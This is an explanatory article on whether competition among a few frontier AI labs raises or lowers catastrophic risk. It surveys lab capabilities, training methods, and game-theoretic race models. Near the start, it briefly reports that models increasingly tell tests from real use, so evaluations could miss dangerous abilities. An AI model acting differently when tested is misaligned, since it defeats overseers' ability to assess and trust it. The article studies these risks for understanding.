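# Competition among a few large AI labs and the risk of catastrophe

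## The labs, their shared method, and how industry structure could matter

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. As of December 2026, there are only a few. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead. Meta spends on a similar scale but has had weaker results so far, and a group of Chinese companies is some months behind. They all compete for customers, researchers, chips and money, and they build much the same kind of system.

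Many AI safety researchers worry that competition among the labs itself raises the risk of catastrophe, meaning harm on the scale of mass death or permanent loss of human control, caused by advanced AI or its misuse. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, gives some reasons to take that risk seriously. It reports that several companies added safeguards to their 2025 models because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. It also reports that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so testing could miss a dangerous ability. A lab with no competitors could run into both problems too.

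Industry structure means how many labs compete, how close they are in capability, how similar their methods are, and what they gain by being first. The question is whether catastrophe would be less likely with one lab, with thirty, or with the same four using different methods. People who have thought hard about this give opposite answers, partly because they have different features of the structure in mind. For example, a lab whose nearest rival is a year behind is in a very different position from one whose nearest rival is three weeks behind, though both could be in an industry of "a few large labs".

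### The labs in December 2026

The newest flagship model from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9. The two share the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse, while Mythos is for vetted customers in biology and cybersecurity. Google's DeepMind unit builds its Gemini 4 models. Meta, the owner of Facebook, introduced Muse Wonder in October. xAI, now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX, makes Grok.

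The main Chinese developers are Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. Most of their best systems are open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The leading American models are closed, so customers can use them only through the company's own service or a partner's. There are exceptions in both countries. Amazon had mostly hosted other companies' models on its cloud. On December 1 it released an open-weight model named Ergo at a tenth of the price of the closed models that outperform it, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Enters the Open Model Race With Ergo*.

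### The shared method

Nearly all of these companies share one method. They train a large transformer network on vast amounts of data, then train it further with reinforcement learning.

A neural network consists of layers of simple arithmetic units, each of which passes numbers to the next layer. The strength of each connection is called a weight, or parameter, and the largest models have trillions of them. A transformer is a neural network with a mechanism called attention, which lets the model take every earlier word into account, to varying degrees, when it processes the current one. Given some text, a language model outputs a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one).

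In pretraining, the first stage, developers collect an enormous amount of text and other data from across the internet and remove duplicates and junk. The model then repeatedly predicts the next token. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts every weight slightly to make the correct next token more probable. According to Bengio and colleagues, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Predicting well requires a lot of knowledge, since the next token may depend on chemistry or on who did what three pages earlier, so the model picks up broad information that nobody put in by hand. The result, called a base model, continues text fluently but is not yet much of an assistant.

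Reinforcement learning comes next. The model attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and the algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In one version, the score reflects human preferences between answers. In another, which has driven much of the recent progress, a program checks the result, such as whether a sum is right or code passes its tests. Labs build or buy thousands of these practice tasks, each with its own checker, and call them environments. This training also teaches models to write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, which lets them use more computing power on harder questions.

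Developers choose the data and the scoring, and training finds weights that score well. No one specifies what the model should do in each situation, so developers test the finished model to learn how it behaves. Every lab that uses this method has a gap between the behavior it rewards and the behavior it gets.

Why does more computing power buy more capability? The best-known answer is a curve that researchers at DeepMind fitted to several hundred training runs (Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*). It relates a model's average prediction error, L, to its number of parameters, N, and the number of tokens it trains on, D:

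L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

E is the error no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable, and A and B are constants. Ten times the parameters cuts the second term by a little over half, and ten times the data cuts the third by a little under half. The computing power needed grows with N times D, so increasing both tenfold takes about a hundred times as much and roughly halves the avoidable error. That is a small gain for so much computing, but it is predictable enough for a company to plan a very expensive training run around it. The curve is fitted to data, and no theory guarantees that it will continue. It predicts error on text, but not which skills appear at what point. In practice, lower error has gone with broader skill. OpenAI recently published this kind of measurement for its own base models over time and proposed it as a gauge of progress, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in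 *AI #197* (2026).

Reinforcement learning gave the labs a second stage of training to spend on. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and found that the best score rose almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the two before. The speedup began in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived and the labs turned to reinforcement learning. The timing doesn't prove that reinforcement learning caused the speedup, but it fits what the labs report about their own work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, for instance, credits the model to big bets on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment.

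The lab that spends the most doesn't necessarily build the best model. In Epoch AI's data, xAI's Grok 4 used an estimated 5 × 10^26 arithmetic operations in training, nearly eight times the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out a month later and scored three points higher. Epoch marks both estimates as speculative. Labs also vary their designs. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world's largest open-weight AI model*, Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters in 896 sub-networks but uses only 16 of those sub-networks for any one request, and Moonshot claims an efficiency gain of about 2.5 times over its previous model. Kimi K3 is still a transformer trained with pretraining and reinforcement learning.

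### How close the labs are

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index in November 2026 (Epoch AI, *The Epoch Brief*, November 11). The previous high was 169, by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch estimated in September that the best score had been rising about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a five-point lead equals about four months of progress at that pace. Within about a week of the new record, Epoch reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it.

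An earlier snapshot, from mid-June 2026, covers more of the field. It lists Epoch AI's scores for recent models, with the range of uncertainty around each.

| Lab | Model | Score | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | 158.4–170.3 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 | 158.2–169.2 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 | 152.5–163.0 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 154.6 | 151.1–162.4 |
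| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max | 153.2 | 150.8–160.4 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 152.7 | 149.0–159.7 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.6 | 151.4 | 148.6–158.0 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 149.7 | 146.9–156.9 |
| xAI | Grok 4.3 Beta | 148.9 | 146.2–155.3 |

Nine labs are within about twelve points of each other, which is less than a year of progress at the pace of 14 points a year. Their ranges overlap so much that the order of adjacent labs means little.

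The leaders appear to have since pulled away from Meta, judging by a different measure, the Intelligence Index of the independent tester Artificial Analysis. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second (Artificial Analysis, 2026), and Muse Wonder scored 44 (Artificial Analysis, November 2026, *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36*). That 44 is not the score of Meta's stronger variant, Muse Wonder Full, and points on this index do not convert neatly into months of lead. Meta is also competing on cost with Muse Ember, which scored 36 at about a fiftieth of Muse Wonder's cost per task.

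Leads at the top have become short. GPT-4 stayed first on Epoch AI's index for roughly a year after March 2023, but Epoch AI found that no later model had led for much more than three months by mid-2026. In late October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on the Intelligence Index from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, as t3n reported in *Anthropic legt nach* (2026), and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 took it back in the second week of November. Which lab is ahead also depends on the task. *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, in Hindustan Times, collected figures showing that Fable 5.2 led a software engineering test with 69.9%, against 65.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 61.2% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Gemini led a test of business workflows with 53.9%, against 51.4% and 41.4% for the other two.

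In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long outsiders take to match the leaders, using open-weight models. For each model, Raschka counted the days between the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score and the day the open model's weights became public. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

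Other methods give longer lags. The UK's AI Security Institute put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025, as NDTV reported in *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox and an advocate of open models, estimated 4.4 months from the length of the tasks models can complete, a method described in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The choice of test seems to matter a lot. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see and so cannot train for. Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint in *On Kimi K3* (2026), giving a median guess of six months for that model where Raschka's method gives three.

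Followers seem to trail the leading labs by three to ten months. This estimate compares only models the public can use. Raschka points out that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so followers could be further behind a leading lab's internal models. AI also progresses more in a month now than it did in 2023.

### Why the field is small, and fierce anyway

Money is the first barrier. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, by Bengio and colleagues' estimate, and the developer must spend it before knowing whether anyone will buy the result. The buildings and chips cost far more. Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending for 2026, Alphabet (Google's parent) up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion (Fortune, October 2026, *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*). Together,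 the four plan to spend as much as $740 billion, though not all of it on AI, compared with about $410 billion in 2025.

Those sums are only a rough guide to who holds the computing power, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is on the list. Both rely heavily on capacity that other companies own. Mowshowitz noted in *AI #192* (2026) that Anthropic recently arranged a $63 billion debt deal to obtain TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs. Anthropic thus depends on Google for hardware, though both are among the two or three closest competitors at the frontier.

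Even companies with enough money cannot always get chips. Only three manufacturers make the advanced memory that AI chips need, according to Transformer's *AI-driven inflation is a political opportunity* (July 2026), and the chairman of one manufacturer's parent group expects demand to exceed supply by about 20% through 2030. Experienced staff are also scarce. Few people have run a training job across a hundred thousand chips, and most of them already work for one of these companies.

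Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, explains how owning a cloud business raises the barriers to newcomers further. A company with its own data centres can reserve scarce processors for itself, spread fixed costs over many products, give developers cloud credits, and put its model into software that people already use. It can supply, invest in and compete with the same customer. Marciniak adds, however, that smaller models, open weights and rented capacity lower some of the barriers, although a newcomer still depends on someone else's chips and cloud.

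Even a few AI labs can compete hard on price. Economists have known since the nineteenth century that two sellers of the same product can undercut each other until price falls to cost. The pressure on prices depends on how good the substitutes are and how easily buyers can switch, and developers can often swap one AI model for another with modest changes to their code. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models, the average price of a paid token fell 83% between January and mid-November 2026, according to *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup*, a UA.News article citing CNBC. Part of that fall probably came from customers moving to cheaper models, so it overstates the price cuts on any single model.

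The best models still bring in money, though. Closed models took 96% of model revenue on OpenRouter between May and September 2025, according to figures in Tom's Hardware. By August 2026, eight of the ten most used models there were open-weight. The two figures are a year apart, but if they still describe the same market, buyers will pay a large premium for the best model and very little for the previous generation.

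Followers keep the leaders under pressure because they can catch up for less than the leaders spent. They can use distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, and Mowshowitz thinks Kimi K3 learned partly from Claude this way. The newsletter Interconnects considers training environments more important. A few American labs pay enormous prices for new ones, and fast followers buy them later at a steep discount. The saving in computing power can also be large, as when DeepSeek-V4-Pro reached GPT-5's level on Epoch's index within about eight months with roughly a seventh of the estimated computation. This alarms the leaders, and *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes the fear that models will become a commodity, which would be disastrous for the profit margins of OpenAI and Anthropic.

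High fixed costs, short leads and a premium for first place give a lab strong reasons to hurry. In late 2025, Google released Gemini 3 Pro, and Anthropic answered within days with Claude Opus 4.5. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly declared a "code red" and brought forward the company's next model, GPT-5.2, which came out on December 11. *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5* (Buntz, 2025) describes this sequence. A year later, Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon two weeks after Gemini 4 Argon, and before the public could use it.

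### Seven routes from structure to catastrophe

Hurried AI development is not necessarily more dangerous. The structure of the industry could change the chance of catastrophe in at least seven ways, most of which could either raise or lower it.

Competition may bring dangerous capabilities sooner, which raises the risk by leaving less time for safety research, for legislation, and for people to adapt. But moving faster could also lower the risk. If the hazard (the rate at which catastrophe occurs, given that it has not occurred yet) is high only during a period when systems are powerful and poorly understood, an industry that gets through that period faster is exposed to the high hazard for less time.

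Safety effort is the money, computing power, staff and time a lab uses to make its systems less dangerous, all of which could go into capability instead. Racing means developing faster, or with less safety effort, than a lab would choose if it had no rivals. People who call competition dangerous usually mean racing. But customers and governments may punish a lab whose systems misbehave, in which case rivalry could increase safety effort. Formal models of the choice between safety and capability give different results depending on their assumptions about what the labs know and how much winning is worth.

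More labs also means more chances for something to go wrong. If each lab independently has a probability p of causing a catastrophe, the probability that at least one of n labs does so is 1 − (1 − p)^n. A 1% risk per lab becomes a total risk of 3.9% with four labs and 7.7% with eight. Fragmentation, an increase in the number of competing labs, therefore raises the total risk if p stays fixed, but p may well change with the number of rivals.

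The failures may not be independent. Labs that share a method, and often data and suppliers, could build systems that go wrong in the same way or at the same time, which is called correlated failure. If one failure is enough for catastrophe, correlation lowers the risk, from 3.9% back to 1% when the four labs fail only together. But correlation greatly raises the risk if the world could survive one bad system because three sound ones would help contain it, since the chance that all four fail goes from one in a hundred million to one in a hundred.

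Rivalry could narrow research, because a lab that spends a year on an unproven method may fall a year behind its competitors. Narrower research raises the risk of catastrophe if the labs' shared method is unusually hard to make safe and a neglected alternative would be easier. But it lowers the risk if safety researchers can all study the same kind of system, so that a technique that works at one lab works at all of them.

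The number of labs also affects coordination. A common rule, meaning a limit that binds every lab equally, should be easier to negotiate among few parties, because four labs make six pairs that have to trust each other and twelve make sixty-six. But when the leading labs are this close together, unilateral restraint is harder, since a lab that slows down or adds safeguards while its rivals remain free to do as they like can lose first place within weeks. A deal among the leaders would also work only for a limited time, because the labs outside it keep working and are only three to ten months behind.

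The last route is concentrated power, where the worry is too little competition. A company or government that alone controlled the most capable AI might use it to take power that nobody could later take back. Whether rule by a few people counts as loss of human control depends partly on definition, but most people who worry about catastrophe worry about this too. Several labs of similar strength can check one another, and outsiders can compare their claims. But a single lab would have no rival to hurry it, and governments would have only one lab to watch.

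## Models in which each lab chooses once between speed and safety

A lab can use its next ten thousand chips to train a bigger model or to test the one it already has. Researchers have modeled this choice with small mathematical games in which all labs decide at once, none can revise its decision, and the decisions together determine who wins and how likely a catastrophe is. Nobody has measured the games' inputs, so the results are not forecasts. They are useful for working out whether a change in industry structure raises or lowers the risk, and under what conditions.

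Theorists solve such a game by looking for an equilibrium, which is a set of choices, one for each lab, where no lab would gain by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium can still be bad for every lab.

### Racing to the Precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013; journal version 2016) sets out a model that many later papers extend or dispute. In the game, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which covers its talent, money and ideas, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions make no difference because only the winner's AI runs.

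The game's last two parameters are enmity, e, and the weight of capability relative to risk-taking, μ. Enmity measures how much a team minds a rival winning. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, so at e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and μ. Dropping every precaution adds at most 1 to a team's score, so capability mostly decides the race when μ is large, but a reckless team can easily beat a more capable one when μ is small.

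In the first case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to AI research at the time, when groups knew what staff and money they had but not how hard the problem was or which approach would work. Because all the teams are in the same position, they choose the same safety level s, and each of the n teams wins with probability 1/n.

Now suppose one team trims its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, however many rivals it has. Winning gives it s, while watching a rival win gives it s(1 − e), so each extra chance of winning is worth the difference, se. The total gain is ε × se/μ. Against that, its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster by ε, which costs it something only if it wins, so the expected loss is ε/n. The team stops trimming when gain and loss are equal:

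s = μ/(en), with disaster risk 1 − μ/(en)

If μ is at least en, every team chooses complete safety and the risk is zero.

With e = 1 and μ = 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams, 75% with four and 90% with ten. Adding teams lowers each team's expected loss from cutting safety, because a team's own recklessness harms it only when it wins, which happens less often with more teams. The gain from cutting safety stays the same. Since e and n appear only as a product, halving the enmity reduces the risk here as much as halving the number of teams. Either change lowers the risk in a four-team race from 75% to 50%.

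### What the labs know about each other

A team that knows its own capability, x, but not its rivals', can fit its safety level to its strength. It beats everyone else with probability (x/μ)^(n − 1). If s′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability, balancing gain against loss as before gives se(n − 1) = x(1 − s′). A straight line solves this equation:

s(x) = x/k, where k = e(n − 1) + 1

Weak teams therefore take more risk than strong ones, and a team is completely safe once its x reaches k. Averaged over all possible winners, the risk of disaster is 1 − nμ/((n + 1)k) when μ is below k, and k^n/((n + 1)μ^n) when it is above.

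When all capabilities are public, only the gap between the two best teams, Δ, matters. Suppose the leader runs at safety s. To overtake it, the runner-up would have to lower its own safety to s − Δ, which is then the probability that its AI succeeds and also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). The two payoffs are equal when s = Δ/e, and if the leader were any safer, the runner-up would do better by undercutting it. Two exactly matched teams therefore take no precautions, and with e = 1, a team with a known lead of 0.1 runs a 90% risk of disaster, however capable it is.

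The formulas give these disaster risks at e = 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams, μ = 1 | Four teams, μ = 1 | Two teams, μ = 2 | Four teams, μ = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No capabilities | 50% | 75% | 0% | 50% |
| Its own capability | 67% | 80% | 33% | 60% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 80% | 42% | 61% |

Knowing more raises the risk of catastrophe because it lets a team match its safety level to its position. An uninformed team has to pick one safety level for every position it might be in, including those where it is far ahead and could win safely. An informed team can cut safety just when doing so is to its advantage. If it knows only its own strength, it cuts safety when it is weak, but a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too, so for large μ the risk shrinks like 1/μ^n. If it also knows its rivals' strength, it cuts safety whenever the runner-up is close.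 Close finishes are much more common than fields in which everyone is weak, so the risk shrinks only like 1/μ.

The risk can be lower when capabilities are public than when each team knows only its own. With two teams, e = 0.5 and μ = 0.5, it is 67% with public capabilities and 78% with private ones. In that race, even the strongest possible team takes large risks if it doesn't know its rival's capability, whereas a team that knows how far ahead it is will sometimes take fewer.

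Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the danger of public information about capabilities comes mostly from an extreme assumption. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Their two-player version makes the outcome partly random, with a parameter for decisiveness, meaning how much a small lead raises the chance of winning. When players learn each other's capabilities, those who are far apart compete less and those who are close cut corners on safety. The second effect dominates only when the race is highly decisive. At moderate decisiveness, public information is often safer, because cutting corners raises the chance of winning less and only closely matched players still do it.

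The present race appears not to be very decisive, because the lead has changed several times in 2026 without ruining the labs that lost it. It could become more decisive if the best model greatly speeds up work on its successor, since a lead of a few weeks might then grow instead of shrinking. The labs can see each other's released models but not their internal ones, so their knowledge of each other's capabilities falls somewhere between the private and public information cases.

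### How many labs, and whose mistakes count

In *Racing to the Precipice*, adding teams increases the danger when capabilities are either unknown to every team or public. When each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can reduce it. With e = 0.5, the risk for two teams is 0.75/μ^2 once μ is above 1.5, and the risk for five teams is 40.5/μ^5 once μ is above 3. At μ = 3, five teams run a 17% risk and two teams run 8%. The five-team risk falls faster as μ rises, because only weak teams take risks with safety and the strongest of five teams is rarely weak. The two risks are equal where μ^3 = 54, or μ is about 3.8, and at μ = 5 the risk is 1.3% with five teams and 3% with two.

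This exception is narrow because both risks are already about 5% at the crossing point, so extra teams help only in races where skill has removed most of the danger. Armstrong and colleagues add that anyone who split a team to exploit the effect would have to stop the halves from remembering each other's capabilities.

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, gets a much broader reversal by changing which labs' mistakes cause a catastrophe. Each of N labs chooses x, how loosely it restricts its AI. If any lab's x exceeds a hidden threshold, everyone suffers the catastrophe, which is worth −1 to each lab. Otherwise, one lab wins a prize worth π. Each lab's chance of winning is its x^α divided by the sum of x^α over all labs, where a larger α makes looser restrictions count for more.

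A lab working alone would choose a safe level. With rivals, every lab ends up equally loose, since a lab that is stricter than the loosest one gives up some chance of winning without making anybody safer. The lab that values winning most sets the level for all of them. And two labs are the worst case, as long as no lab values the prize more than survival. In Polborn's worked example, risk rises in proportion to x and the prize is worth a tenth as much as survival. At α = 3, the least risky equilibrium has a catastrophe probability of 6.7% with two labs, 5.2% with four and 2.6% with ten. At α = 30, the figures are 42%, 35% and 21%. (There is also always an equilibrium in which every lab is as reckless as possible, because one lab's restraint is pointless once another has none.)

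Extra labs help in Polborn's model but hurt in Armstrong's *Racing to the Precipice* because the models differ on when a lab's recklessness can destroy it. In Armstrong's model, this can happen only if the lab wins, so adding rivals lowers the danger a lab faces from its own recklessness. In Polborn's, it can happen whether the lab wins or loses, so adding rivals leaves that danger unchanged. More rivals instead reduce the benefit of recklessness, because a small further cut in safety is less likely to put a lab ahead of nine competitors than ahead of one.

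Whose safety matters depends on the type of catastrophe. If the first system to pull far ahead takes control and shuts down the rest, only the winner's safety matters. If the danger is a terrorist who gets help with a biological weapon, the attacker can use whichever capable model has the weakest safeguards, even if its maker is behind in the race. Emery and colleagues studied an intermediate case, where total risk depends on a weighted sum of the winner's and the loser's safety. For plausible weights, the race became more dangerous as the loser's safety counted for more, because losers tend to be the weaker players, who skimp most on safety, and because each player relies on the other's caution.

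Polborn's result also depends on the keenest lab valuing the prize equally in the smaller and larger fields. Real labs differ in how much they value winning, so a larger field is more likely to include one that values it highly. If going from two labs to four adds one that values the prize at 0.2 instead of 0.1, Polborn's formula gives a risk of 9.7% at α = 3, up from 6.7% for the original pair.

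### Dividing a fixed pool of resources

A year later, Polborn co-wrote a paper that suggests the opposite about the number of labs. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance that AGI ends in catastrophe but delays its arrival.

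They then hold the industry's total resources fixed and divide them among more firms. With more firms, a larger share of those resources goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. The incentive is similar to the one in *Racing to the Precipice*. A lab that will probably lose gets little from making its system safe, and its caution barely delays AGI, so it gains more from trying to get ahead.

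A fixed pool of resources is a fair description of an industry short of advanced chips, at least over a year or two. It describes Amazon's entry less well, because Amazon brings its own money and data centres, adding resources as well as a competitor.

The model also has a critical market size, beyond which firms no longer expect to gain from achieving AGI but race anyway. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose the prize is worth 100 and every firm loses 50 in a catastrophe. With two equal firms and a 20% risk, each has a 40% chance of a safe win, worth 40, and an expected loss of 10 from catastrophe, for a net expected gain of 30. With ten equal firms and a 40% risk, each has a 6% chance of a safe win, worth 6, and an expected loss of 20 from catastrophe, for a net expected loss of 14. Each firm still races, because it would expect to lose 20 if it dropped out while the other nine carried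 on at the same risk.

UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the authors work, quotes Dziuda as explaining that a catastrophe hits a firm whether or not it is in the market, so the firm may as well try to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes the same point about the timing of deployment. The catastrophe appears in every player's payoff and cancels out of the comparison between racing and waiting, so a worse catastrophe would not deter anyone from racing. This holds only if a lab's own decision leaves the total risk unchanged, which is roughly true for one of ten similar labs and much less true for one of two.

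In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, extra resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but they lower the risk only if the number of firms is below the critical size, where firms put more into both safety and capability. Above that size, extra resources raise the risk. A plausible reason is that a firm with few rivals expects AGI to be worth having and uses some of the extra resources to protect it, whereas a firm with many rivals has little to gain except beating them. A tax on computing power could therefore make a thirty-firm industry safer and a three-firm industry more dangerous. Nobody knows whether the present industry is above or below the critical size, because that size depends on how much the firms value the prize and fear the catastrophe.

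Consolidation can improve outcomes in this model, and Dziuda suggests combining a limit on the number of competitors with support for those that remain. The model leaves out the danger of concentrated power, so it can't show whether a single lab would be safer overall. If one firm convincingly commits to moving slowly and investing in safety, its rivals feel less pressure and slow down as well, which can leave all of them better off. This result is more hopeful than the usual worry that unilateral restraint just gives rivals the lead, but it depends on rivals believing the commitment. Adding a government project that puts safety before speed has a similar effect. It offers a safer route to AGI and leads private firms to be more careful. If the government later told the project to prioritize winning, it would become another competitor in the race.

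In 2023, Emery (now Emery-Xu) and Trager also worked with Jensen to model how the price of computing power affects safety. In their model, when the competitors are alike, a higher price makes them safer only if performance grows faster with spending than safety does. A large enough subsidy to a single competitor can make disaster very unlikely, but subsidising one that is only slightly more safety-conscious than its rivals often increases the risk.

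### When the prize divides and safety costs no speed

Most of these games have one winner who takes everything, whereas in the AI business so far several labs have sold similar models at the same time. The race is safer when the gap between winning and losing is smaller, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) calculates the size of this effect for a windfall clause, under which every lab promises in advance to donate a share τ of any enormous profits from AI. A lab minds seeing that money go to good causes less than it minds seeing a rival keep it, so the clause makes losing less bad as well as making winning less valuable. This changes behaviour as much as multiplying enmity, e, by (1 − τ)/(1 − τw) would, where w measures how much the lab dislikes the donations on the same scale as e.

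If the labs pledge half and w is 0.4, enmity falls from 1 to 0.625. With two teams, μ = 1 and public capabilities, this lowers the disaster risk from 67% to 49%. Bova and colleagues find that labs gain most from signing when the race is most dangerous, and they suggest a contract that takes effect only if every competitor signs. Enforcement is the weak point, because a lab that had just won such a race might be powerful enough to ignore the courts.

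Being first can also be a disadvantage. In *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), two firms each release their AI early or late. Releasing early wins a larger market share, but the product may be unsafe. A firm that waits can run its own imperfect tests and see what happens if its rival releases early. When private tests are poor and the two systems are very similar, both firms may wait too long, each hoping the other will release first. When tests are good, both may instead release too early.

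Premature release becomes more likely as the two technologies become more alike. An early lead in market share is valuable only if both products turn out to be safe, because an unsafe product has to be withdrawn and then no longer competes with the other. The more similar the products are, the more often both are safe. A shared method may therefore increase the pressure on frontier labs to release early, in addition to any tendency of their systems to fail together.

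The assumption that safety always slows a lab down is questionable. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) point out that hasty development could cause small accidents and a public backlash that slows a developer down. Labs also use a lot of computing power to serve customers. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models a lab that divides its computing among capability research, safety research and customers, while a regulator limits how much service the customers lose. In this model, extra computing for safety can come entirely from the customers' share, and every new capability then arrives on the same date as before.

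In Gan's baseline, moving customers' computing to safety research, with most of the shift early on, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the danger was lower to begin with. Of the rules tested, the best one that also slowed capability research did at most one percentage point better. These percentages depend on assumed rates of learning about safety, so the small difference between the rules is more informative than the percentages themselves. Gan's model also has a regulator but no rival labs, whereas a real lab that gave its customers slower service would lose some of them to a competitor, along with the revenue that pays for its next training run. Requiring every lab to reserve the same share of its computing for safety research would remove much of that problem.

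### Is it a prisoner's dilemma?

People who think racing is unavoidable often call it a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if neither does. If AI development has this structure, a promise to slow down would not hold without enforcement, because each side would break it even if sure that the other would keep it.

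Abraham and colleagues used a simple game between two countries, which applies equally well to two labs, to test whether the name fits. Each player chooses a baseline pace or an accelerated one. The first to reach AGI gets a payoff of A and the other gets B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the player at the baseline pace wins with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, each player loses c because of the added danger. When the rival stays at the baseline pace, a player who accelerates therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) from the better chance of being first and loses c.

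If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2, the gain from accelerating is 0.3 × 80 = 24. If c is below 24, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is above 24, a player whose rival is holding back does better by holding back too, so mutual restraint is an equilibrium. Mutual acceleration is also an equilibrium, because once one player accelerates, both lose c whatever the other does. Theorists call this a coordination game or a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a hare if they doubt the other.

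*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that the race is a stag hunt, against Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who in 2024 called the hope of an international safety treaty fanciful. Suppose a joint pause is worth 0, winning is worth W, catastrophe is worth −D, and whoever builds the AI causes a catastrophe with probability p. If the rival pauses, building alone is worth (1 − p)W − pD, which is negative, and so worse than pausing, when p is above W/(W + D). This threshold is 10% for someone who thinks catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% for someone who thinks it is ninety-nine times as bad. How bad it would be to lose to a rival doesn't affect the threshold, because the rival has paused.

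Several leaders of frontier labs have put the probability of catastrophe at 10% or more, so by their own estimates they may be in a stag hunt. But the game is a stag hunt only if every lab would rather pause when the others do. A lab that puts the risk at half a percent, or cares much more about winning, would build while the others paused, and its rivals would then want to build too. As in Polborn's model, the keenest player determines the outcome for everyone, and a larger field is more likely to include a lab keen enough to build alone.

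*Racing to the Precipice* has a similar threshold, at μ = en. Below it, every team would be better off if all chose complete safety, but each would then reduce its own safety slightly, much as in a prisoner's dilemma. At or above it, complete safety is stable and there is no dilemma. Better relations or fewer teams lower en, which can move a race from the first case to the second.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that the standard case for racing has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, but disputes those payoffs. It argues that racers overestimate what they would win and that racing makes their opponents more likely to race. The second objection doesn't fit a game of simultaneous choices, in which one side's decision can't influence the other's. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) begins with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which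 the United States and China sabotage each other. After adding several complications that make the rivalry worse, Root finds that existential risk, as it accumulates, could create conditions for cooperation.

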